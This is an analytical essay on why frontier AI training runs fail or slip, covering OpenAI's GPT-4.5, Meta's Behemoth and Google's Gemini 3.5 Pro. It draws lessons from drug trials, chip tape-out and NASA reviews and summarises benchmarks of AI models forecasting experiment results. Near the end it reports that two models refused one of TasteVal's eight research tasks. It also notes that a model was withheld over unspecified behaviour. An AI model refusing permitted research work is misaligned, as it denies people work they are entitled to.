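OpenAI published a video discussion of the GPT-4.5 run in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, covers most of it. The project began about two years before the video, when the team knew a large new cluster was coming. Work started about a year before the training run and included scaling studies and several very large de-risking runs. The team wanted a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4, and the project took hundreds of people.

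No single cluster was big enough, so the team trained the model across several and changed how its software managed the state of the run. They started the run with many problems unresolved because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. The new hardware failed often in the early months. At one point the projected time to completion was about two years, but it fell as the engineers repaired faults. Some of the changes they made during the run helped more than they expected. One team member estimated that about half the readings that looked really bad were harmless.

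One bug crashed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run about once every hundred or thousand steps, so it was easy to dismiss. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a simple summation function in PyTorch, a public software library that OpenAI used for a few minor operations. The run used a path through that function that most users never reach. Fixing it also resolved several other bugs whose symptoms had seemed unrelated. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum and calls the errors silent, but the engineer who told the story described crashes.

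A short test could easily have missed this fault. If a crash happens once in 1,000 steps on average, a 100-step test has a 90% chance of running without one. A developer would need to run about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of at least one crash. If the crash rate rises with the number of chips, a test on a smaller cluster would have to be even longer. OpenAI did large de-risking runs but found the cause only during the main run.

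### Whether GPT-4.5 met its forecast

On the day GPT-4.5 launched, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen whether the returns from scaling had begun to tail off. Chen said they had not, because OpenAI projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones and GPT-4.5 had matched the projection. OpenAI has not published the projection, so nobody outside the company can check it.

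Two months before the launch, Seetharaman (2024) drew on unnamed sources for a gloomier account of the project, which OpenAI called Orion. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by OODA Loop, reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs. Each time, new problems arose and the results fell short of what the researchers had hoped. At best, the model beat OpenAI's existing ones by too little to justify the cost of running it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* adds from the same article that there may not be enough data in the world to make Orion smart enough. OpenAI's team later described its best models as limited more by data than by compute.

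Both accounts could be accurate. Scaling laws predict loss, and researchers may have hoped that reaching the predicted loss would bring more useful abilities than it did. The shortfalls may also have occurred in attempts before the final one. When Kantrowitz asked about reports of false starts, Chen said that OpenAI often stops, diagnoses and restarts its runs, and had done so with GPT-4 too.

OpenAI's team measured progress on the company's private code, which it called its best held-out test because the model could not have trained on it. But *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), published by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI discovered partway through its GPT-4.5 work that parts of this code had come straight from public sources, so some of what looked like generalization was memorized text. The article gives no source for this, and OpenAI's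 team was still praising the test in April 2025. A developer can prevent the problem by searching the training data for passages of the held-out text before launch, which takes very little compute compared with a training run.

### Why meeting the forecast was not enough

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). Chen told Kantrowitz that people preferred it to GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. But it cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term.

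Other models were improving faster for less money. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 30.7%, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that works through a question in many steps, solved 61%. The comparison isn't entirely fair because deep research could search the internet, but customers had to choose between the two. However, the GPT-4.5 team said that people liked the model much more than the team had expected.

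OpenAI could have foreseen part of this before launch, because the cost of running a model depends mostly on its size, which the developer chooses. The value of a tenfold step was harder to estimate. It fell while OpenAI was preparing the model, because models that reason at length before answering were becoming the better way to get gains in coding and math. OpenAI was building those models too, so it was better placed than anyone to see the change coming, but it had begun planning GPT-4.5 in about 2023, before the new method was proven.

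### Did OpenAI go two years without a successful large pretraining run?

In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis article, claimed that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-size pretraining run that led to a widely released frontier model since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. GPT-4.5 is an obvious counterexample, since OpenAI planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT customers within about a week of launch. The claim holds only if GPT-4.5 was unsuccessful, not broadly deployed or not a frontier model. There is some support for the last of these, because OpenAI's technical paper at first said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, though OpenAI deleted the line within hours.

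There is better evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had fallen behind. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* described it as an area where the company had recently struggled. Chen said in a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that OpenAI had spent the previous half year "supercharging" its pretraining, and he claimed that it could now easily match Google's Gemini 3 in pretraining. The interview came out before the SemiAnalysis article, so he was not replying to it, but a company that spends half a year rebuilding a team has usually seen a weakness there.

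GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 did not have fully retrained bases. The gap between fully retrained base models was therefore about 14 months counting from GPT-4.5, or 23 months counting from GPT-4o.

A gap between new base models doesn't prove that any runs failed. Chen attributed the long wait for GPT-4.5 largely to OpenAI's work on reasoning models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that companies at the time lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also serving customers and running experiments. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI tried and failed or put its chips to better use.

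### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta never released Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou call it a failed run and list what they believe went wrong. Their list is an outside firm's view, and Meta does not appear to have published its own account.

To save memory, Meta split the text into fixed blocks and let most attention layers look back only within the current block. In those layers, the first token of each block could attend to nothing before it. A model that reasons at length often writes more than one block, so it may lose track of its own argument. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed this. A toy run testing whether a small model could recall a value from the previous block could have given an early warning.

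Behemoth also began training with expert-choice routing, in which each expert might choose from about 128,000 tokens at a time. A finished model generates one token per request at each step, so its experts have far fewer to choose from. Meta switched to ordinary token-choice routing partway through training, and the result was meaningfully worse than a model trained with token choice from the start. This account matches the rumor in Dwarkesh Patel's notes, but both may come from the same people.

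Meta also changed its data mid-run, from public collections to text from its own web crawler. Its team struggled to clean and deduplicate the new text because it had not tested those steps at full scale. SmolLM3's team avoided this risk by testing each new data mixture on a checkpoint first.

According to SemiAnalysis, some of Behemoth's architecture choices went into the run without proper ablations, and nobody had the authority to choose between competing research directions. A de-risking ladder doesn't help if a company lets changes skip it. Meta still used Behemoth's outputs to train two smaller models, Maverick and Scout.

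### Gemini 3.5 Pro and other shelved models

In May 2026, Google wrote that it looked forward to releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month. On September 30, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company no longer planned to release it, as The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports. The cancellation is therefore certain, while the explanations come from unnamed employees:

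- Search Engine Journal relays a Bloomberg report that Google had updated the model's training data to improve its coding, and that the results were disappointing.
- Google discarded several internal candidates because they were too little better than Flash, its smaller and cheaper model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, cites.
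- Current and former staff told Axios that poor morale had contributed, in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

Shao also reports that changes to Pro take more compute to test than changes to Flash, so Google's teams could try more ideas in parallel on Flash. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, and each raised the standard Pro had to beat. A Pro candidate could have met its forecast and still not been worth releasing. The reports don't establish whether the discarded candidates came from separate pretraining runs or from different post-training of one base model, which would have taken much less compute.

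The problem with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior, which kept it off the market. Small RL runs, like those OpenAI used in August, are the natural way to test for such problems, but developers can't yet be sure that good behavior in a small run will carry over to a larger one.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia chips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek does not appear to have confirmed it. A long, stable run on a large Ascend cluster, using an older recipe that already worked, would have tested the chips separately from the new model.

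Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had dropped a model called Arrakis by mid-2023 because it missed expectations. OpenAI had hoped that Arrakis would let it run ChatGPT at lower cost.

### What these failures cost

Of these cases, only Orion seems to have a published cost estimate. Seetharaman estimated the compute for a six-month run at around half a billion dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for 250 million hours, or about 58,000 chips for six months, which is within the range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5.

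Two full runs would cost $1 billion, a fifth of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. If OpenAI stopped the first run halfway, the total would be $750 million. The waste was smaller than either figure because the project produced a model that OpenAI could sell and learn from.

The cost is smaller when a developer can keep the base model, as OpenAI reportedly hoped to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a $500 million project spent 70% of its compute on pretraining and 30% on RL, a developer that discarded only the RL stage would lose $150 million and keep the $350 million base model. OpenAI has not published the real split.

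Delays are easier to measure than dollar costs. Microsoft had expected Orion by about the middle of 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out at the end of February 2025, about eight months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival that started eight months later could get the same result with about half the compute (3^(8/12) ≈ 2.1). By the same calculation, Google's three-month delay from June to the end of September would save a rival about 24% of the compute.

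| Case | Time lost | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | About 8 months | OpenAI's own discussion, and unnamed sources for the shortfalls |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | An outside firm's beliefs about the causes |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | At least 3 months, then canceled | Google for the cancellation, unnamed employees for the causes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Press report |
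| DeepSeek on Huawei chips | Several months | Unnamed sources |

The damage to a company's position can be larger than the compute bill, but it is much harder to attribute to one run. After Behemoth, Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for about $14.7 billion, at a valuation of about $30 billion. That is as much as 29 runs at Seetharaman's price. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou describe the purchase as a direct response to Llama 4's data problems, but it also brought Meta new leaders and engineers it might have wanted anyway. In early September 2026, Google's best available model ranked only tenth on one widely watched index and its flagship was still unavailable, but neither fact shows how much revenue Google lost.

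### Why there is no failure rate

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often flagship training runs fail, because companies announce the models they release and rarely mention those they abandon. Reporters hear mostly about the famous failures. Open projects publish more, but their runs are smaller, and teams that finish a model have more reason to write about it than teams that give up.

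Unreported failures could greatly change the estimated failure rate. If the public knows of 20 released models and four failed runs, the apparent failure rate is 17%. The true rate is 29% if those four are half of all failures, and 67% if they are a tenth.

Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Chen says that stopping and restarting is an ordinary part of building a model, so a definition that included restarts would cover nearly every flagship run at OpenAI. Counting only canceled models would leave out GPT-4.5.

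## Staged decisions in drug trials, chip manufacture and spaceflight

Drug companies, chipmakers and space agencies also run cheap tests before making expensive commitments that are hard to undo. Laws, industry surveys and public inquiries have made many of their results public, including the bad ones, so we can see which habits have helped.

### Drug trials and their success rates

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), considers approving it. The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes the phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 80 volunteers to check its safety and how long it stays in the body. In phase 2, they try several doses on a few hundred patients, often measuring something in the blood instead of whether patients live longer or feel better. Phase 3 usually has 300 to 3,000 patients,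 lasts longer, and measures the outcomes that matter to them.

A flagship run is most like a phase 3 trial, since each is the first test at full scale. But a phase 3 trial usually has a control group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment, so the company finds out whether the drug helped. An AI developer would have to train a second flagship model to find out whether its recipe helped.

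Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, followed 41,040 industry programs, each testing one drug for one disease, between 2000 and 2015. They compared their results with earlier estimates, including an industry analysis covering 2006 to 2015.

| Estimate | Passed phase 1 | Passed phase 2 | Phase 3 to approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
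| Wong and colleagues, all diseases | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues, cancer | 57.6% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, vaccines for infectious disease | 76.8% | 58.2% | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Industry analysis, all diseases | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |

The three phase rates in the first row multiply to about 23%, not the overall 13.8%, because Wong and colleagues treat unfinished programs differently in the two calculations. They count a drug as passing phase 1 once it enters phase 2, even if it is still in trials, but leave every unfinished program out of the overall rate. Failures tend to finish sooner than approvals, so the overall figure is probably a little low. It also depends on how researchers treat missing records. If a drug appears in phases 1 and 3 but not in phase 2, Wong and colleagues assume it passed phase 2. The older method, which makes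 no such assumption, gives 6.9% on the same data.

Even drug companies know their base rate of success only to within a factor of about two, and it changes over time. The success rate for cancer drugs was 1.7% in 2012 and 8.3% in 2015. A rough base rate is still very useful, because a company that knows about one program in ten succeeds has reason to doubt a team that puts its own chances at 80%. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, attributes about 75% of the cost of developing drugs to the ones that fail.

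### When phase 2 and phase 3 disagree

The FDA report collects 22 cases since 1999 in which a promising phase 2 result did not hold up in phase 3. The product turned out not to work in 14 cases, to be unsafe in one, and to have both problems in seven. FDA staff picked these cases from a larger pool to cover many kinds of product, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen, but they do show how a smaller test can mislead.

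Several products improved a proxy measure without helping patients. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in phase 2. It did the same in a phase 3 trial with more than 15,000 participants, but those taking it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. Pfizer had reportedly spent over $800 million on it. A developer that picks a recipe by the base model's benchmark scores takes a similar risk, because it wants a model that is good after post-training.

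Other phase 2 trials were too short. Bitopertin reduced some symptoms of schizophrenia by 25% in an eight-week study of over 320 patients, but two phase 3 studies that lasted at least a year found no significant benefit. Trial results can also be noisy. A skin patch for nerve pain in people with HIV seemed to work in an uncontrolled study of 12 patients and then in one large controlled trial, but not in a second trial of similar design.

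Companies can also get better at passing the early test without getting better at the later one. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that roughly 80% to 90% of molecules discovered with AI passed phase 1, well above the historical average, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which is no better than usual. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether the idea behind the treatment is right. The sample is small, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* relays the objection that most of these projects chose well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

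### Assurance, stopping rules and AstraZeneca's gates

Statisticians design a trial to have a certain power, the probability that it will succeed if the drug works as well as assumed. Managers often read 90% power as a 90% chance of success. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell pointed out in 2005 that the drug may not work that well, and proposed averaging the power over all the effects the drug might have, weighted by how likely each one is. They called this average assurance.

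Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its drug works as hoped and a 40% chance that it does nothing. The trial has 90% power, and a useless drug would pass it 2.5% of the time. The assurance, which is the overall probability that the trial succeeds, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 55%. An enormous trial with nearly 100% power would raise this only to 61%, because there would still be a 40% chance that the drug does nothing. Companies can also estimate this probability by simulation. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* simulates trials using the size of the study, the variability of the outcome and assumptions about the drug's true effect, and accounts for the selection that drugs go through before reaching a later phase.

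The same calculation works for a scaling sweep or a pilot run. If a team is 60% sure that a change helps at large scale, it should expect the change to fail even an excellent pilot about 40% of the time. A team whose pilots nearly always pass has either chosen very carefully what to pilot or made the passing threshold too low.

Large trials often have an independent monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial continues. The company's own staff usually can't see which patients are getting the drug. Boards have to allow for the number of times they look. If a drug does nothing and the board tests the data five times at the usual 5% level, it will find a "significant" result at some point about 14% of the time. A common rule, which O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979, therefore requires much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, it stops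 the trial at the first look only if chance would produce such a result at most about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold is close to the usual 5%.

Torcetrapib's trial ended three years early, after its monitoring board found excess deaths. An AI researcher who watches two recipes train and declares a winner the first time one pulls clearly ahead makes the mistake that rules for stopping trials early are meant to prevent.

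The best-known evidence that a company can improve its decisions comes from AstraZeneca. In 2011, after reviewing its failed projects, it began to judge each one on whether it had the right target in the body, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. It also tried to encourage "truth seeking" over pushing projects forward. Its researchers reported in 2018 that the share of drug candidates that got from nomination through phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company was assessing its own reform without a comparison group, and it may also have taken on easier projects. Still, a nearly fivefold rise is hard to explain by luck or easier projects alone.

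### Chip tape-out

Chip designers send a finished design to a factory in a step called tape-out. The factory needs a mask set, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip, and a leading-edge chip can have more than 60 layers. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* estimated in 2022 that a mask set cost more than $1 million for 28-nanometer chips and more than $10 million at 7 nanometers, and would approach $40 million at 3. A $500 million training run costs about as much as a dozen 3-nanometer mask sets.

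Before tape-out, when a chip design is sent for manufacture, engineers check it in simulation, prove some of its properties mathematically, and run its software on an emulated chip. *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designed a processor, says that estimates often put this verification at over half of total spending. By comparison, ablations took about 30% of the compute Hugging Face used for SmolLM3's ablations and main run combined.

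Chipmakers regularly fix bugs in production, so *Design Conductor*'s other claim, that this "is not an option", is too strong. They correct the design, make at least some new masks and manufacture the chip again. This is called a respin and takes a few months. Intel needed six versions of its Ice Lake server chip, which first ran in December 2018 and went on sale in April 2021. By mid-2022, Intel had made 12 versions of the next one, Sapphire Rapids, which was still not ready. SemiAnalysis argues that the delays hurt Intel far more than the cost of the masks did.

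First-silicon success, the share of chip projects whose first manufactured version is good enough to sell, has fallen sharply. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that it fell from a historical level of around 30% to 24%, and then to 14% in the 2024 edition of a long-running survey by Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, and the Wilson Research Group. The latest edition, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants, 320 of them working on the kinds of chip that need a tape-out. Only 5% of that group reported first-silicon success, and most projects were behind schedule.

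The fall from 24% to 14% is doubtful because the recruitment method changed between the two surveys. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after 2024 as equivalent. The fall from 14% to 5% is more reliable because both surveys recruited in the same way. But 5% of 320 people is only 16, and the participants included many who work on complex AI chips. The survey's lead researcher, Harry Foster, says the data don't show any single cause.

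An executive at Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. The 5% figure therefore doesn't imply a 95% failure rate, because first-silicon success counts even budgeted respins as failures.

In Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster attributes the hardest chip failures to interactions between parts that different teams own, a problem the 801-30B team would recognize. He describes chips in which each block is correct, every formal check passes and the software starts up in emulation, yet the product fails.

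Chip verification is only partly comparable to training because it checks a design against a specification. Engineers know what a multiplier should output, but nobody can write down the correct loss for a new recipe at full size. The chip industry's methods therefore suit the parts of a run that do have right answers, such as the data loader, the tokenizer, the gradient sums and the code that resumes from a checkpoint. Several of the most damaging known faults were in these parts, and they went undetected because nobody had tested the code under the conditions of the real run.

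Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has tried to reduce respins by threatening engineers' jobs. According to Wccftech, he said that engineers should get a chip right in its first version, will keep their jobs if it takes a second, and will be fired if it takes more. This may well make teams verify more carefully, but it also gives them a strong reason to play down a fault they find in the second version, and playing down faults has proved dangerous in spaceflight.

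### Spaceflight: commitments, confidence and pressure to launch

NASA splits each project into phases separated by key decision points, where a senior official decides whether the project continues. The most important comes after preliminary design, when the agency commits to a launch date and a cost for building the spacecraft. An independent review board assesses the project before the decision.

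Since 2009, NASA has generally budgeted its large projects at a 70% joint confidence level, meaning a 70% chance of finishing both within budget and on time. Analysts estimate this chance by simulating the schedule thousands of times with uncertain costs and durations and counting how often the project meets both limits. A project with a 70% chance of meeting its budget and a 70% chance of meeting its deadline would have only a 49% chance of meeting both if the two were independent. Because late projects also tend to cost more, the true figure would be between 49% and 70%.

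AI developers could apply this rule to a flagship run almost unchanged, since its cost and release date are both uncertain and hardware faults affect them together. At one point during GPT-4.5's training, the projected time to completion was about two years. A developer that had simulated failures beforehand would at least have known how likely such a long run was.

Before each launch, NASA also holds a flight readiness review, at which managers and contractors certify that their parts are ready. The space shuttle *Challenger* passed its review in January 1986. The night before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against flying below 53°F because the cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing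 its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' original advice. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and each safe landing had made the damage seem more acceptable.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and management said about 1 in 100,000. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle in 25 flights was about 22% at the engineers' rate and about 0.025% at the managers' rate.

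In 2003, a piece of insulating foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had struck shuttles before without disaster. The investigating board found that managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station, and that engineers worried about the foam had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them.

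In early development, SpaceX instead builds rockets quickly, flies them without a crew, and expects to lose some. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008. The first full test flight of its Starship rocket, in April 2023, ended in an explosion after about four minutes. On the fifth flight, 18 months later, the company caught the returning booster with its launch tower. This approach works because each test flight costs little compared with the whole program, and a real flight reveals faults that no ground test would. When SpaceX carries astronauts for NASA, it too goes through readiness reviews.

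For an AI developer, the equivalent of a SpaceX test flight is a pilot run or a mid-sized model, not the flagship. Google's four Flash releases in about four months of 2026 are closer to this approach than anything it did with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### What carries over to a training run

AI researchers have drawn on these fields, though mostly for other purposes. König and colleagues borrowed the idea of a treatment from medical trials to work out why experiments on small models mislead. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases draw on aviation and nuclear power, but they concern whether a run is safe, not whether its recipe is good. Published accounts of how developers choose what to scale rarely seem to mention drug trials or spaceflight.

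The easiest practice to copy is writing down the criteria before the results come in. Before a scaling sweep, a team might decide to adopt a change only if its efficiency gain is at least 5% at the two largest sizes and isn't shrinking with scale. That takes an hour and makes it much harder to talk oneself into a favorite idea afterward. The team should also write down who can grant an exception. Otherwise, under deadline pressure, it can start treating results outside the limits as normal because nothing went wrong last time, as NASA did with foam striking the shuttle.

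Independent review is harder, because the people who understand a recipe best are usually the ones who built it. *Columbia*'s investigators thought reviewers needed technical knowledge and freedom from schedule pressure. An AI company could get both from a senior researcher working on a different model generation. OpenAI's guidelines would give its head of safety a veto over a run, which provides some independence, but the other reviewers may include people who want the model released. According to SemiAnalysis, the trouble with Behemoth at Meta was that nobody had the authority to choose.

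Recording probabilities takes little effort, and a small number of them can expose overconfidence. If a researcher says "90% sure" about 20 changes and only 14 work at the next size up, a well-calibrated researcher would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The NASA managers whose estimates Feynman criticized could not have learned this from shuttle flights because there were too few, but an AI developer runs hundreds of small experiments a year.

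Stopping rules need more adaptation. A drug trial that stops early rarely restarts, and a launched rocket can't return to the pad. A training run can pause and resume from a checkpoint, and a one-day pause lengthens a 100-day run by about 1%. A developer can therefore use more sensitive alarms than a drug trial's monitoring board does. A rule for giving up altogether matters more for training runs than for trials, because checkpoints make it tempting to keep trying one more fix.

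AI developers have no simple way to make up for the lack of a base rate. Drug companies can look back on thousands of programs, and since 2007 US law has required them to register their trials, which makes failures harder to hide. Even so, *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* finds that most studies of failed drugs never appear in a peer-reviewed journal. An AI developer may have had five flagship runs, each with a different recipe. If four succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%, and the next recipe will be different again. The developer can make a better comparison between sizes within its own ladder, by counting how often a change that helped at one size still helped at the next.

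## How well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running

A developer that records its researchers' forecasts can also record an AI model's, and during 2026 several teams began scoring forecasts made by models. The teams tested three abilities: predicting an experiment's result before it runs, choosing which experiment to run next, and judging from the early part of a run whether the rest is worth the compute. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

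### Predicting a result before the experiment

In an early test published in 2025, Wen and colleagues asked language models which of two research ideas would score higher. The answer doesn't show how much better a model expects one idea to be, which a developer needs to know before spending money. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the score itself.

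The team used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included spotting toxic comments, identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each task, the team started from a solution that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. Three AI models each proposed and implemented 12 changes per task, such as averaging the solution's predictions with those of a second model. The team could analyze 269 of the resulting 288 ideas.

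Five models then predicted the score after each change. Their input was the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the edited code. Because the tasks use different scoring scales, the team measured every score change in standard deviations of the actual score changes on the same task.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
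|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But a developer sees the predictions before knowing the actual effects, and Opus 5.5's predictions overstate the differences between changes. When it predicts one standard deviation more improvement, the actual improvement is only about 0.8 larger (last column, calculated as the R² divided by the column before it). So a developer that picks changes by their predicted gains should expect about a fifth less improvement than Opus 5.5 predicts.

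An R² of 0.49 is still useful for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and outcomes are normally distributed, the idea a model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, where gains are measured relative to the average idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, and a developer with a new kind of problem won't know beforehand which of these tasks it resembles.

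The 82% is probably higher than a developer would see in practice. To get a spread of outcomes, the team asked the models to make the score worse in half of the cases, using plausible changes rather than sabotage. A developer's candidates are all changes that somebody expects to help, so the good ones are likely to be harder to tell from the bad.

### Predicting how changes combine

The 269 ideas each changed an existing solution one step at a time, so they provide little evidence about the interactions between changes that make a flagship recipe hard to design. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such interactions directly, using 30 datasets and ordinary data-analysis programs that run without a GPU. Each program has four or six on-off switches, which give 16 or 64 combinations. An agent reads the code, sees the scores with every switch off and with every switch on,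 and may measure a limited number of other combinations. It then predicts the score of every combination.

Ning and colleagues ran all the combinations, so they know the effect of each switch in every setting. In 24 of the 36 test conditions, at least one switch helped in one setting and hurt in another, with both effects larger than 5% of the range of scores. In one document-search program, a switch raised the quality score by 0.160 when a second option was off and lowered it by 0.084 when that option was on. An ablation that changed only the first switch would have found only one of these effects.

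They also found that picking the best combination of switches is easier than estimating what each switch does. After eight requested measurements, a simple regression that allows for interactions between pairs of switches found the best combination on 15 of 22 datasets. In 13 of those 15 cases, its estimate of at least one effect was still off by more than 10% of the range. A team can therefore choose a good recipe but be mistaken about why it works, which matters when the team later changes one part.

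Ning and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models on 12 of the four-switch programs. They scored each prediction table from 0 (errors at least as large as the typical true effect) to 1 (a perfect table). The smaller model, Flash, scored 0.147 higher than a standard statistical model fitted to the same measurements. The larger model, Pro, failed to produce one of its 12 tables and scored about the same as the statistical model overall. Reading the code may have helped Flash, but both models come from one developer and the programs are tiny compared with any language model.

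### How TasteVal scores the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently a model chooses experiments when it can learn from each result. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar example. In it, a researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a 33.5-million-parameter model. The score is the trained model's average loss across the languages.

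The model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. This keeps the tested model's programming skill from affecting its score. Each attempt ends after 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields to attempt the tasks under the same limits, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models, usually six times per task.

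The compute multiplier is the computation the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needs to reach it. Because the two rarely finish with the same score, the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. If the expert finishes with 100 points after 40 hours and a model passes 100 points after 16 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5, however many points it scores later. If another model finishes with 80 points after 40 hours and the expert passed 80 after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another cancel out.

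This method can't separate models that are far better or far worse than the experts. The newest models were therefore measured against Opus 5.0, which was closer to them in ability, and the results were converted using models that could be measured against both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
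| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's computation to reach the same score, and its whole interval is above 1, the value for matching the experts. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and Astra include 1, so either could be worse than the experts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed their results.

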